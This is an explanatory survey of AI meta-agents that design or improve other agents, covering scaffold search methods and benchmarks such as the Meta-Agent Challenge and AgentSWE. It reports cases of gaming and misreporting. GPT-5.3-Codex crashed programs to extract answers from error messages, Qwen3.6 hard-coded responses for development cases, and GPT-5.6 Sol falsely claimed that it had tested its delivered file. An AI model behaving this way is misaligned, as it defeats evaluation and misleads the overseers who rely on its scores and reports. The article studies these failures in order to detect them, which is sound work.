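# AI agents that design other agents: held-out evaluation and controls against gaming

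## What is a meta-agent, and what does it build?

A meta-agent is an AI agent whose task is to build or improve another AI agent. In current research it is usually a coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, which reads files, writes programs and runs them. A researcher gives it a goal, a workspace and a time limit, and it delivers a program that repeatedly calls a language model to do some job, such as repairing software or answering science questions. The program and the model it calls together make up the built agent.

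Getting a meta-agent to produce an agent is now easy. Judging that agent is harder, because the meta-agent has spent hours trying to raise its score, and the score can rise even when the agent hasn't improved.

### The model and its scaffold

A language model on its own takes in text and returns text. It keeps nothing between calls, and it cannot open a file or run a test. An agent is a language model together with a program that lets it act in steps, use tools and keep state. That program is called a scaffold or, in many papers, a harness.

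A simple scaffold for repairing software sends the model a description of the bug and a list of available commands. The model returns text that names a command, such as a search for a particular function. The scaffold runs the command, adds the output to the conversation and calls the model again, repeating this loop until the model signals that it has finished or time runs out. Even this small program involves many design decisions, such as how much of the history to send each time, what to do when a command fails, and whether to attempt the whole task three times and keep one of the results.

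In *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) write the agent at time $t$ as a pair, $A_t = (\theta_t, \Sigma_t)$, where $\theta_t$ is the model's parameters and $\Sigma_t$ is the scaffold, which they divide into prompts, memory, tools and control logic. An agent can be improved by training, which changes $\theta$ and is slow and expensive, or by editing $\Sigma$, which leaves the model unchanged, costs less and is easy to undo. The meta-agents discussed here mostly edit $\Sigma$.

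Such edits can greatly improve an agent's performance. In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a coding agent rewrote its own scaffold over 80 rounds while the model inside it, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stayed frozen. The share of tasks solved on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bugs in public code, rose from 20% to 50%. The changes were fairly mundane. The starting agent could only view or replace whole files, and a later version could view selected lines and replace a single passage. Other versions made several attempts at a task and used a model to choose among them. Some of the rise may be luck, since the search picked its winner by scores on the same benchmark. But luck on SWE-bench would not explain why the winning scaffold also raised the score on Polyglot, a coding benchmark that this search had not used, from 14.2% to 28.9%.

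Scaffolds written by people show the same effect. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 solves 45.9% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro under a standardised scaffold and 55.4% under Claude Code. The difference is larger on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% with a scaffold that carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep, and 99.9% with one that also preserves the model's reasoning between calls and condenses long conversations. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same two changes for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

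The size of the effect varies. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, collects results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on software repair that range from 33.6% to 53.6% depending on the scaffold. For the stronger Claude Opus 4 and 4.5, the range is only 73.2% to 77.6%, and that range pools two models. Still, the 37-point gap for GPT-6 Astra suggests that scaffolds do not, as a general rule, stop mattering as models improve.

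How much the scaffold matters seems to depend on the benchmark at least as much as on the model. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measures how closely the rankings of the same models on the same tasks agree under different scaffolds. Agreement is 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce published research, and 0.15 on OnlineMind2Web, where they operate websites (the interval is wide, from almost zero to 0.58). In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), which runs three models under three scaffolds on 642 coding tasks, the scaffold mainly changes how many tokens are used. Kimi K3 uses 1.3 million tokens per solved task under one scaffold and 2.6 million under another. A designer who works only on the scaffold can therefore gain a lot on some tasks and very little on others.

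### Why automate the design, and what replaced proof

People still write the prompts, choose the tools and design the control flow for most scaffolds by hand. *The Meta-Agent Challenge* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats this manual work as the bottleneck that meta-agents might remove. There is also practical demand, since *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) notes that many users of coding agents are not engineers, and that some of them now delegate the building of an agent for a recurring job. The larger motive is automated AI research. If agents can improve agents, part of the work of advancing AI no longer needs people. *The Meta-Agent Challenge* offers its test as a proxy for that ability, but it is a partial proxy at best, because the built agent must use a fixed model and the test does not involve training a better one.

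The idea of a program that improves itself is much older than language models. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that may rewrite any part of its own code if it first proves that the rewrite helps. The program starts with an ordinary problem-solving routine and a proof searcher. The searcher's axioms describe the hardware, the program's initial code, whatever is known about the environment, and a utility function, typically the expected sum of future rewards. The searcher generates candidate rewrites, each paired with an attempted proof, until it proves that making one of them now yields higher utility than leaving the code alone. The program then carries out that rewrite, which may replace the proof searcher as well.

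This rule accounts for future rewrites, because leaving the code alone includes the option of finding a better rewrite later. A rewrite that provably beats leaving the code alone therefore also beats waiting. Schmidhuber derives from this that every accepted change is globally optimal, relative to the axioms and the available resources. He also notes that some useful rewrites are out of reach even for a machine with unlimited computing power, because Gödel showed that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains true statements it cannot prove. A realistic machine must also pass over any improvement it cannot prove within its time and memory.

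For agents built around language models, proving that a change will help is hopeless in practice. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that gains a tool for running tests. The effect of this seemingly obvious improvement depends on how the model was trained and on the task, and a tool that suits one setup may confuse an agent in another. Nobody has axioms from which to derive the effect. Zhang and colleagues, like the designers of other current systems, therefore run the new version on a set of cases and count the successes. Testing works, but it covers only the cases somebody chose and lacks a proof's guarantee for everything the axioms describe.

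### A running example: twelve hours and a small model

In one task from the Meta-Agent Challenge, Lu and colleagues give a coding agent 12 hours to write a program that solves problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school competition in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. The coding agent, for instance Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6, is the meta-agent. It gets no credit for solving the problems itself, because the program has to solve them later without its help.

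When the program, which is the built agent, is tested, it must call Qwen3-8B, a small language model that runs on a single graphics processor. This fixed model is called the runtime model. A separate, stronger model writes the program. Every designer's program must use the same runtime model so that the comparison is fair. If one program could call a more capable runtime model, we couldn't tell whether a higher score came from the design or the model.

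The meta-agent writes a single Python file containing an agent class with one required method, "solve". The method receives a list of problems and a time limit and must return an answer for each problem. The meta-agent decides how the method does this. A plain version sends each problem to Qwen3-8B once and extracts the number from the reply. A better one might send each problem many times and take the most common answer, or have the model write a short calculation and run it. The file can import extra software packages, but the rules forbid using other language models or downloading the test problems from the web.

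While it works, the meta-agent can test its program and get feedback on a development set of 60 problems from the AIME of 2022 and 2023. A separate program, the evaluation service, grades the results and holds the correct answers in a container that the meta-agent cannot read. When the meta-agent submits its file, the service runs it and returns the overall accuracy and whether each answer was right, but not the correct answers. The meta-agent then revises the file and submits again. For a quick check, it can ask the service to run the program on only the first few problems.

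After the 12 hours, an automatic verifier runs the file on 60 other problems, from the 2024 and 2025 AIME. These problems are the held-out set, which is kept from the meta-agent during those hours and used only for the final score, the fraction that the built agent solves. The AIME problems are public, however, and Lu and colleagues acknowledge that a model may have seen them in its original training.

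The performance of a small model such as Qwen3-8B depends heavily on the program that runs it. Using that model, a program written by Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 80% of the held-out problems, while three attempts by another designer, Kimi K2.5, solved 32%, 70% and 3%. A baseline written by people averaged 73%, so a designer can easily produce a program that does worse than the baseline.

Wang and colleagues use the same basic arrangement for a different kind of assignment, and call the meta-agent a builder. Most of their tasks describe the desired agent in ordinary language, as a customer might, and provide only two development cases. Before the final test, they freeze the delivery by recording the program and its software environment and checking that neither has changed since. The six held-out cases test parts of the description that the two development cases don't cover.

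### Three different failures

Suppose the AIME program scores 90% in development, and the meta-agent ends its session with a message that the work is complete and fully tested. Several things could be wrong, and people often treat them as one problem.

The score may come from reward hacking, which means raising it in a way the task's designers did not intend. An example would be secretly calling a stronger model than Qwen3-8B. In a real case, from the science part of the Meta-Agent Challenge, the meta-agent GPT-5.3-Codex submitted programs designed to crash and collected all 591 development questions and their answers from the error messages. Lu and colleagues later described the case in detail and reported that the attack did not carry over to the held-out set.

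Overfitting means fitting a design to the development cases so that it does worse on others, and it can happen without breaking any rule. If a designer tries forty prompts on the same 60 problems and keeps the one that scores best, that score will be partly luck. Wang and colleagues report a cruder case, in which the model Qwen3.6 had to build an agent for analysing databases. It wrote a script that looked for phrases from the two development cases and ran queries prepared for them. The script scored 96 out of 100 at the end of development but failed all six held-out cases. It was one of eleven agents in that study that finished development at 90 or more but averaged 9.9 on held-out cases.

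The two studies classify a hard-coded script like that differently. Wang and colleagues discuss it as overfitting, while Lu and colleagues forbid hard-coding development data in their instructions, and their auditor treats hard-coded answers as cheating. The script can be both, since overfitting refers to the effect on new cases and reward hacking refers to how the score was obtained.

The remaining failure is a false self-report, in which the designer's closing message about what it built, tested and achieved contradicts the record of its work. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, reported that its finished program for repairing code produced the required output on both development cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run. Wang and colleagues found such contradictions in 6 of 42 final reports on agents built from scratch, and in 3 of 19 on agents that the designer had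 to improve. A report that describes the development tests correctly does not count as false just because the agent later fails on held-out cases.

Overfitting, reward hacking and false reporting can each occur without the others. For example, an overfitted agent may come with an honest report, and a false report doesn't change any score. They are also detected in different ways. Overfitting shows up as a gap between the development score and the held-out score. Reward hacking that fails to raise the held-out score may be visible only in the logs and the submitted code. Catching a false report requires comparing it with what the designer did.

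## How does a meta-agent search for a better agent?

Without a proof that a design will help, a meta-agent has to work by trial and error. It writes an agent, gets a score and tries again. In the earliest systems, a fixed program written by people runs this cycle and calls on the meta-agent only when it needs new code:

1. Run a few simple starting agents on the development set, and store the code and score of each in an archive, $A$.
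2. Choose which entries of the archive to show the meta-agent. Call this selection $\phi(A)$.
3. Ask the meta-agent for a new agent, $f$, given $\phi(A)$.
4. Run $f$ on the development set, let the meta-agent repair it if it crashes, and record its score, $s$.
5. Add $(f, s)$ to the archive and return to step 2, until a fixed number of rounds is over.
6. Take the agent with the best development score and run it on the held-out set.

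*Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (El, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2025) calls this pattern "sample-evaluate-iterate". The meta-agent handles only step 3 and the repairs in step 4. Later systems differ mainly in how many of the other decisions the meta-agent makes.

### Writing whole agents in code

*Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024) introduced the pattern with an algorithm called Meta Agent Search. Most earlier attempts at automation tuned only an agent's prompts. In Meta Agent Search, the meta-agent writes the whole agent in Python, which can express any combination of prompts, tools and control flow. A framework of fewer than 100 lines handles routine jobs such as calling the model, so the meta-agent has to write only one function, "forward", which takes in a task and returns an answer, much like the "solve" method in the AIME example.

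In each round the meta-agent, GPT-4, reads the entire archive, describes a new idea and turns it into code. It then reviews the design twice to check that the idea is new. The search program runs the new agent on the development cases, which Hu and colleagues call validation data, and the meta-agent gets up to five attempts to fix any errors. The agent enters the archive with its score, even if it is poor.

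Some meta-agent searches keep poor agents because a weak design may contain an idea that a later design needs. In a run on ARC, a set of puzzles about transforming grids, the best agent used an elaborate feedback system to refine its answers. The parts of that system had appeared separately in rounds 5, 11 and 12, in agents that did not score well.

The held-out gains varied a lot by subject. With GPT-3.5 as the runtime model, the best agent the meta-agent designed solved 53.4% of the problems in MGSM, which contains school mathematics questions in several languages, while the best hand-designed agent solved 39.0%. On reading comprehension, they scored 79.4 and 65.8 out of 100. The meta-agent's designs led by only 3.7 points on general knowledge and 3.0 on graduate-level science, about the size of the error margins. Hu and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 lacked the knowledge to answer those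 questions and that no scaffold could supply it.

The results on other models need more caution. For ARC, the three agents with the best *test* accuracy were run on stronger models, where the best of them reached 48.3%, compared with 39.3% for the best hand-designed agent. Those three agents were selected using the test puzzles, so part of that lead may be luck.

### Does the archive help?

The ARC run makes the archive look essential. El and colleagues tested this by changing only $\phi$, the choice of what the meta-agent reads. In one version it read every earlier design, as in Meta Agent Search. In another it read only the seven starting agents, so it could not learn from its earlier designs. In a third, "evolutionary" version, it read the seven best agents found so far.

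GPT-4o wrote the agents and GPT-3.5 ran them. Each version had three searches of 30 rounds, and the agent with the best development score won each search. The development and held-out questions did not overlap. Most datasets had 128 development questions and 200 held-out questions.

| What the meta-agent reads | Development average | Held-out average | DROP (reading) | MGSM (maths) | MMLU (general knowledge) | GPQA (science) |
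|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every earlier design | 55.0 | 52.2 | 71.9 | 41.2 | 66.2 | 29.7 |
| Seven starting agents | 60.0 | 55.9 | 72.6 | 51.8 | 67.8 | 31.3 |
| Seven best so far | 60.3 | 55.2 | 73.2 | 53.5 | 65.8 | 28.5 |
| No search (best starting agent) | – | 49.0 | 64.8 | 38.4 | 62.8 | 30.0 |

*The dataset columns give held-out scores.*

The meta-agent did worse when it saw all its earlier work than when it saw none. This was true on all four datasets, though most of the gap comes from MGSM. The evolutionary version leads by 0.3 points on the development questions, but on the held-out questions it trails the version that ignores earlier designs by 0.7 points. Neither difference means much with three searches per version, although El and colleagues also conclude that the evolutionary version improves performance further.

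The MGSM figure of 41.2% is also far below the 53.4% that Hu and colleagues reported for the same kind of search. The two studies used different designers and question samples, so this isn't an exact replication, but it suggests that the result of a single search can overstate how well the method works.

El and colleagues also asked when a search pays for itself. A search has a one-off cost, $C_0$, for writing and scoring all the candidates. The winning agent then costs $c_d$ per question and answers a share $p_d$ correctly, while the best starting agent costs $c_h$ and answers a share $p_h$. Over $n$ questions, the designed agent's cost per correct answer is $(C_0 + n c_d)/(n p_d)$. This falls below the starting agent's cost, $c_h/p_h$, once

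$$n > \frac{C_0}{p_d\,c_h/p_h - c_d}.$$

If the denominator is zero or negative, no amount of use recovers the design cost. This happens whenever the running cost has grown by at least as large a factor as the accuracy. It was the usual outcome, because the designed agents cost more per question than the starting ones. Only the version of the search that ignored earlier designs broke even, and only on two datasets, DROP and MMLU, at about 15,000 questions. The prices and models behind that number are out of date, but the condition still rules out most scaffolds that make ten calls to gain three points.

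### An agent that rewrites itself

In Meta Agent Search, the designer doesn't improve even when the agents it designs do. The Darwin Gödel Machine removes that limit by having each agent rewrite its own code. Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent that gets better at coding benchmarks also gets better at improving itself, since the agents are coding agents and their scaffolds are code.

The archive starts with a single agent. In each round, the search program picks a parent from the archive. Any agent can be picked, but the probability rises with its score and falls with the number of working children it already has. The parent reads the logs of its own benchmark attempts, proposes one new feature and builds it into its own code. The resulting child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit a codebase, whether or not it scores higher than its parent.

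Testing every child agent on a full benchmark would cost too much, so on SWE-bench each child first attempts 10 tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more. Only children that solve over 40% of those 60 tasks and rank in the archive's top two are then tested on 200 tasks.

The rise from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench took about two weeks. Twice in the best agent's lineage, a child scored worse than its parent, and a search that kept only the current best would have dropped that lineage. Zhang and colleagues also ran the search with the original agent as the designer throughout, and the gains tapered off early. When they dropped the archive and always edited the latest version, one bad edit held back every later version.

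In a separate run on Polyglot, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks that guided the search, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The starting agent did about equally well on both, so the 50 tasks were no easier, and the winner's extra seven points on them probably come from selection on those tasks. The 16.5-point gain on the full benchmark is still large. The SWE-bench winner's advantage also carried over to a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with which it scored 59.5% and the starting scaffold 19.0%.

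These results come from a time when models were much weaker. The self-improvement was also only partial, because the agent could rewrite its tools and its way of working but not the archive or the rule for choosing parents.

### Giving the designer the full record

The finding that earlier designs don't help has two possible explanations. Either a meta-agent can't learn from its past attempts, or it gets the wrong information about them, such as a score that shows that an agent failed but not why.

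*Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) tested the second explanation by giving the designer the code, scores and execution traces of every earlier scaffold, with a separate folder for each scaffold. The traces are complete logs of prompts, replies and tool calls. The designer is Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6, and it edits a single Python file that controls the prompts, retrieval, memory and flow of a fixed model.

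One evaluation can produce 10 million tokens of logs, far too many for a model to read at once. The meta-agent therefore searches the folders with ordinary file commands and opens the files that look useful, a median of 82 per round in the most demanding setting. This means the meta-agent itself now makes the choice in step 2 of the loop above.

In a text-classification task, the median candidate scored 34.6% when the designer had only the code and scores of earlier attempts. Adding summaries written by a model barely changed this (34.9%), but access to the raw logs raised it to 50.0%. These are development scores, but a median isn't inflated by picking one lucky candidate, as a best score can be. This supports the view that past attempts are useful to a designer that can find out what went wrong.

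The reported gains differ in how far they can be trusted:

- On held-out text classification, the winning scaffold scored 48.6% and the best hand-designed one 40.9%. The lead came from predicting criminal charges and diseases, while on a chemistry dataset the new scaffold was slightly worse. On nine datasets that played no part in the search, the lead shrank to 2.9 points.
- On 200 held-out olympiad problems, a scaffold that looks up similar solved problems gained 4.7 points on average over no lookup, across five models. It gained only 1.3 points over a standard keyword search. Lee and colleagues call all five models held out, although one of them had guided the search.
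- On TerminalBench-2, a set of 89 command-line tasks, the search and the final score used the same tasks. The result for Opus 4.6 was 76.4%, against 74.7% for a hand-designed scaffold from which the search started. That is a difference of one or two tasks.

Lee and colleagues defend the last choice by arguing that 89 tasks are too few to split. They checked the scaffold for text copied from particular tasks, which would detect memorised answers but not a scaffold selected because it scored well by chance.

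Other groups have since tried different designers. *HERO* (2026) reruns the method as a baseline with GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex as the designer, and keeps the starting scaffold if no candidate beats it. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) trains a model to edit the scaffold while it solves tasks, without an outside designer, and reports that a model with 8 billion parameters performs comparably on the text-classification task.

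The Darwin Agent Team's *HarnessX* (2026) also starts from full logs but goes through fixed stages before editing the agent. The designer, again Opus 4.6, first condenses the logs from about 10 million tokens to roughly 10,000. It then lists the failures and the kinds of change it hasn't tried, writes candidate edits to the prompts, tools, memory or control flow, and criticises them. Finally, an ordinary program rejects any edit that breaks a task the agent previously solved.

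The average gain across three runtime models and five benchmarks was 14.5 points. The largest gain was for a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, which went from 53.0% to 97.0% on ALFWorld, a benchmark of household tasks. However, these are peak scores on the same tasks that guided the edits, and there was no held-out test.

Some scores also fell steeply after peaking. GPT-5.4 rose from 45.5% to 63.6% on software repair by round 3, then fell to 50.9% by round 5. On GAIA, a benchmark of research questions, it peaked at 73.8% and ended at 49.5%. The rule against breaking solved tasks should have prevented this, but a task counted as solved if either of two attempts succeeded, so an edit could make the agent less reliable on many tasks without any of them counting as broken. Keeping separate scaffolds for different groups of tasks fixed the problem and raised the GAIA score to 87.4%, though this was still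 measured on the tasks used for the search.

### Editing the interface, or the search itself

A meta-agent can also change what the built agent can do on a computer. An agent that works through a mouse and keyboard may fill in a spreadsheet cell by cell when one line of code would do. In *Evolving Agent Interfaces*, Agashe, Yang and colleagues (2026) have a meta-agent build a repository of better operations, with notes on when to use them. Both the meta-agent and the built agent run on Qwen3.8-27B.

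This designer gets much less feedback than the one in Meta-Harness. It reads logs from 30 invented tasks, without labels showing which attempts succeeded. Scores on another 15 tasks, taken from the real benchmark, determine which repositories become parents for the next round. The designer never sees those tasks or scores, so it can't tailor its code to them.

Selection can still reward luck, because 15 tasks give a noisy score. In a second experiment, on scientific software, one repository scored 73.3% on its first evaluation, but its average fell to 60.0% after a repeat evaluation.

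The headline result is 21.3% on OSWorld V2, a benchmark of 108 computer tasks, against 5.6% for the same model with a fixed interface. Very little of that gain comes from the search. Moving the model to a scaffold that lets it run code, without a repository, raised the score to 15.7%, and adding the starting repository raised it to 19.4%. The search's thirty rounds of design then increased the number of solved tasks from 21 to 23, but the 108 tasks include the 15 used for selection. Two other searches ended with the same number of solved tasks as the starting repository, though both earned more partial credit. On the scientific software, the search added six solved tasks out of 169.

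*Harnessing Agentic Evolution* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes AEvo, a system in which the meta-agent edits the search procedure itself. The record $C_r$ contains everything a search has produced by round $r$, including the candidates, scores, logs, failures and costs. The procedure $\Pi$ turns this record into the next batch of candidates, $c_{r+1} = \Pi(C_r)$. In Meta Agent Search and the Darwin Gödel Machine, people write $\Pi$ and it stays the same throughout. In AEvo, the meta-agent reads the record, rewrites $\Pi$ and lets the new version run for several rounds before intervening again.

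One run on ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to ARC, began with a procedure that simply rewrote the best agent so far. The meta-agent first changed this procedure to sample several attempts and score them. It then repaired the code that read the feedback and allowed more rounds of correction. When progress stalled, it discarded stale feedback and asked for more varied attempts, which produced a stronger agent. Its next two changes made things worse.

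With Gemini 3 Flash as the runtime model, AEvo reached 53.8% on Terminal-Bench and 47.0% on ARC-AGI-2. The best of five fixed procedures reached 44.3% and 36.0%. Each figure is the best score reached within 20 rounds, averaged over three runs, so the scores for both AEvo and the fixed procedures include some selection luck.

AEvo also costs about three times as much per round, but a bigger budget might not have let the fixed procedures catch up. Meta Agent Search, the strongest of them on ARC-AGI-2, found its best agent in round 3 and did not improve on it in the remaining 17 rounds.

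### From search procedures to coding agents

A meta-agent that can choose what it reads and rewrite its search procedure may not need a human-written one. In *HarnessX*, the Darwin Agent Team tested this by replacing its four-stage designer with a single Claude Code session per round, using the same model and surrounding tools. The single session scored 86.4% on GAIA and the four-stage designer scored 87.4%, a difference well within the noise for 103 tasks. The single session used about 14% more tokens.

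A comparison in *Harnessing Agentic Evolution* supports the same conclusion, although the task was to reduce the processor cycles a program needs rather than to design an agent. Codex working alone got the program down to 1,667 cycles and Claude Code to 1,615, while the best purpose-built search procedure reached only 2,411.

Codex still benefited from some outside structure. On its own, it stopped improving after round 4, and Zhang, Gu and colleagues observe that coding agents often give up once progress becomes difficult. When AEvo managed the rounds and kept the records, Codex reached 1,138 cycles.

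Lee and colleagues think this approach became practical only around early 2026, when coding agents improved sharply. The Meta-Agent Challenge and AgentSWE both rely on it. In the AIME task, nobody tells the coding agent to keep an archive or how to pick a parent. It decides how many designs to try, what to compare and when to stop.

This freedom makes the result harder to judge. A fixed loop runs every candidate on the same cases, stores every score and uses a known rule to choose which candidate to deliver. A coding agent may test one version on five problems and the next on sixty, lose track of which did better, or deliver a file that it never ran, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in the code-repair task. The agent's environment now has to provide the controls that the loop used to provide.

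## How is a test of agent design set up?

A test of a meta-agent must specify in advance what the agent receives, what it must submit, how much time and computing it may use, and how the submission is scored. *Auto-Enhance*, by Brown, Labib and colleagues, took early steps towards such a test. In it, a "top-level" agent tries to raise the scores of "reference agents" on tasks borrowed from other benchmarks. Later tests have much the same outline, but their details differ so widely that a score of 30 may mean quite different things in different tests.

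Three of the main tests require the designer to deliver an agent: the Meta-Agent Challenge, AgentSWE and *AIE-Bench* (Mishra, Palanimalai and colleagues, 2026). Two others apply the same idea to related parts of AI research. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) requires a trained language model, and *AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) requires the code that trains one.

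| Test | What the designer receives | What it hands in | Budget | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-Agent Challenge | A runtime model and a development set | A Python program | 12 or 24 hours | Share of held-out cases solved |
| AgentSWE, creation | A written request and two cases | A complete agent | 8 hours, 10 submissions | Average grade on six held-out cases |
| AgentSWE, editing | A product, a feature request and two cases | A patch | 5 hours, 5 submissions | Average grade on six held-out cases |
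| AgentSWE, optimisation | A working agent and 10–50 cases | An improved agent | 16 hours, 5 submissions | Share of the gap to 100 closed |
| AIE-Bench | An agent, with limits on what may change | A modified agent | A limited number of trials | Gain over the original agent |
| PostTrainBench | A base model, a target benchmark and one GPU | A trained model | 10 hours | Weighted average over seven benchmarks |
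| AI4AI-Bench | A research codebase and one GPU | Training code | 4 hours, then a rerun of up to 12 | Progress from the original code towards the best possible result |

### A hidden target and a clock

The AIME task is one of five in the Meta-Agent Challenge. Lu and colleagues write all five as the same constrained maximisation:

$$A^* = \arg\max_{A \in \mathcal{A}} \ \mathrm{Score}(A, D_{\text{test}})$$

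subject to

$$\mathrm{Time}_{\text{dev}}(M) \le T_{\text{dev}}, \quad \mathrm{Cost}(M) \le R_{\text{dev}}, \quad \mathrm{Time}_{\text{test}}(A) \le T_{\text{test}}, \quad \mathrm{Cost}(A) \le R_{\text{test}}.$$

The designer $M$ must find the program $A$ that scores highest on the held-out set $D_{\text{test}}$, out of all the programs $\mathcal{A}$ that fit the required interface. The designer works with limited time and a limited number of model calls. The agent it builds has its own limits during the final test, because otherwise a designer could raise the score by having the agent sample each answer thousands of times.

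The designer can't solve this problem directly because it never sees $D_{\text{test}}$. During the development phase, its only guide is its development scores. The verification phase begins when the time is up. The automatic verifier scans the workspace for rule violations, then runs the program on the held-out set and records a score between 0 and 1.

The built agent has to schedule its work within the "solve" method, because a single time limit covers the whole batch of problems. If time runs out before the method returns, the program loses every answer it hasn't saved.

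Development time is also limited. The evaluation service runs one program at a time, and the sample call in the AIME instructions allows a program up to six hours. A designer whose program used all six hours could test it only twice in a 12-hour session, so the option to run only the first few problems is important.

The AIME instructions suggest techniques to the designer, including voting among several solutions, checking and correcting an answer, and turning the problem into code. The designer also gets the published notes on how best to use Qwen3-8B. A designer that settles on voting may therefore have followed a suggestion rather than discovered a method.

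The five domains use these cases:

| Domain | Development set | Held-out set | Runtime model | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 60 problems, AIME 2022–2023 | 60 problems, AIME 2024–2025 | Qwen3-8B | 12 |
| Graduate-level science | 591 questions, Humanity's Last Exam | 198 questions, GPQA Diamond | Qwen3-8B | 12 |
| Competitive programming | 732 problems, LiveCodeBench | 323 problems, LiveCodeBench | Qwen3-8B | 12 |
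| Software repair | 250 bugs, SWE-Bench Verified | 250 bugs, SWE-Bench Verified | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24 |
| Command-line work | Terminal-Bench Pro | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24 |

(Lu and colleagues give 24 hours for the last two domains in their description of the experiments, but 12 hours when they describe the best agents from those domains.)

For the three domains that use Qwen3-8B, each evaluation has one dedicated A100 graphics processor, so the processor's speed limits how often the program can call the model. The science task also allows 2,500 web searches in each phase.

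How much the two sets differ depends on the domain. In mathematics, they come from different years of the same competition. In software repair, they come from one benchmark, split so that few codebases appear in both sets. In science, the designer develops on one benchmark and takes the final test on another, so a gap between its two scores isn't clear evidence of overfitting, because it may reflect a difference in difficulty.

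The results tables compare each designer with a "Human Baseline", whose meaning varies by domain. For software repair and command-line work, it refers to two human-engineered agents, OpenHands and Terminus-2. Lu and colleagues name no engineered agent for mathematics, science or programming in the main text. The only other baseline they describe there is a "Naive Agent", a minimal program with a standard prompt and no optimisation, which they regard as a lower bound.

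The "Human Baseline" in those three domains is therefore probably the naive agent, although the paper never confirms this. If so, the 73% baseline in the AIME example is roughly what Qwen3-8B scores with almost no scaffold. A designer that scored below it would have built something worse than a minimal scaffold, and a designer could beat it without matching an expert.

### A customer's request with two examples

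In the Meta-Agent Challenge, the designer has a numerical goal. Wang and colleagues instead start from a customer's request, which consists of a goal, an interface (how to start the agent and which files it must produce), constraints, and the available resources.

The ten creation tasks begin with an empty workspace. Wang and colleagues base each task on an open-source agent that does a specialised job, such as proving theorems or analysing databases. They describe what the existing agent does, then add further requirements. GPT-5.6 Sol drafts the materials, and Wang and colleagues check and revise them.

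One creation task is to build an agent that translates scientific PDFs. The agent has ten minutes per case to produce a translated PDF and an offline viewer that shows the original and the translation side by side and links matching paragraphs. In one of the two development cases, the agent must translate a four-page English note with a scanned page and a landscape page into Simplified Chinese. In a held-out case, it must translate a two-column paper into Japanese, including a paragraph that runs across two pages.

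Each of the ten editing tasks starts from a specific version of a real product, often a coding agent such as OpenHands or Aider. The designer must add a capability without breaking what the product already does, and may change only certain parts of the code. In the OpenHands task, the new capability is a record of unfinished work that lets the product recover from a crash without doing anything twice.

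Each submission during development runs on the two visible cases and earns a score and a summary of what went wrong. The rule for choosing the final version differs between creation and editing:

- For a creation task, Wang and colleagues freeze the workspace as the designer leaves it, including any changes since the last submission. This is how GPT-5.6 Sol could deliver a code-repair agent that it had never run.
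- For an editing task, they freeze the last accepted submission. A designer that keeps working and never submits anything delivers nothing.

All built agents run on GPT-5.6 Sol in the creation family and on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in the editing family. In the AIME task, a strong designer writes a program for a weak model, but in a creation task the designer can be the weaker model, as when the much smaller Qwen3.6 designs an agent that will run on GPT-5.6 Sol.

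The quality that Wang and colleagues want to measure is fidelity, or how well the built agent $\hat{a}$ serves the request $q$:

$$F(\hat{a}; q) = V(\hat{a}) \cdot \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{X}_q} \ \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \hat{a}(x; E)} \left[ \mu_q(x, y) \right].$$

Here $x$ is a case that could arise from the request, and $y$ is what the agent does with it in the environment $E$. The grade $\mu_q(x, y)$, between 0 and 1, measures how well that outcome satisfies the request. The formula averages the grade over all such cases, and over repeated runs of each case, because a language model can respond differently each time. The validity gate $V(\hat{a})$ is 1 if the agent meets the mandatory conditions, such as starting up and producing readable files, and 0 if it doesn't.

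Nobody can compute these averages exactly, so Wang and colleagues estimate them from one run on each of six held-out cases, scored out of 100. They also apply the gate to each run separately, whereas the formula has a single gate for the whole agent. Suppose two of the six runs fail to start and the other four score 40. The task score is then

$$\frac{0 + 0 + 40 + 40 + 40 + 40}{6} = 26.7.$$

If the gate had applied to the whole agent, the two failures would have reduced its score to zero. An agent that started every time and scored 26.7 on each case would get the same task score as this one, but it would need a different kind of repair.

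If a run passes the gate, a language model grades its result against a rubric for the task. In the PDF task, 35 points depend on a complete and accurate translation, 35 on preserving formulas, figures and data, and the remaining 30 on things such as layout and the viewer. Serious faults also cap the total score. For example, an agent that leaves a quarter of the text untranslated can score at most 35.

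The ceilings can keep a score very low. In one held-out case, the version of OpenHands that GPT-5.6 Sol had edited achieved none of the five required outcomes and scored 4 out of 100. It earned two of those points for honestly reporting that it was blocked.

One weakness of this arrangement is that, in the creation tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol drafts the materials, runs inside the built agents, grades the results and competes as a designer. A preference for certain kinds of output, shared across these roles, could favour its own designs. The risk would be greater if the judge graded code, but the rubric covers only what the agent produces on a case.

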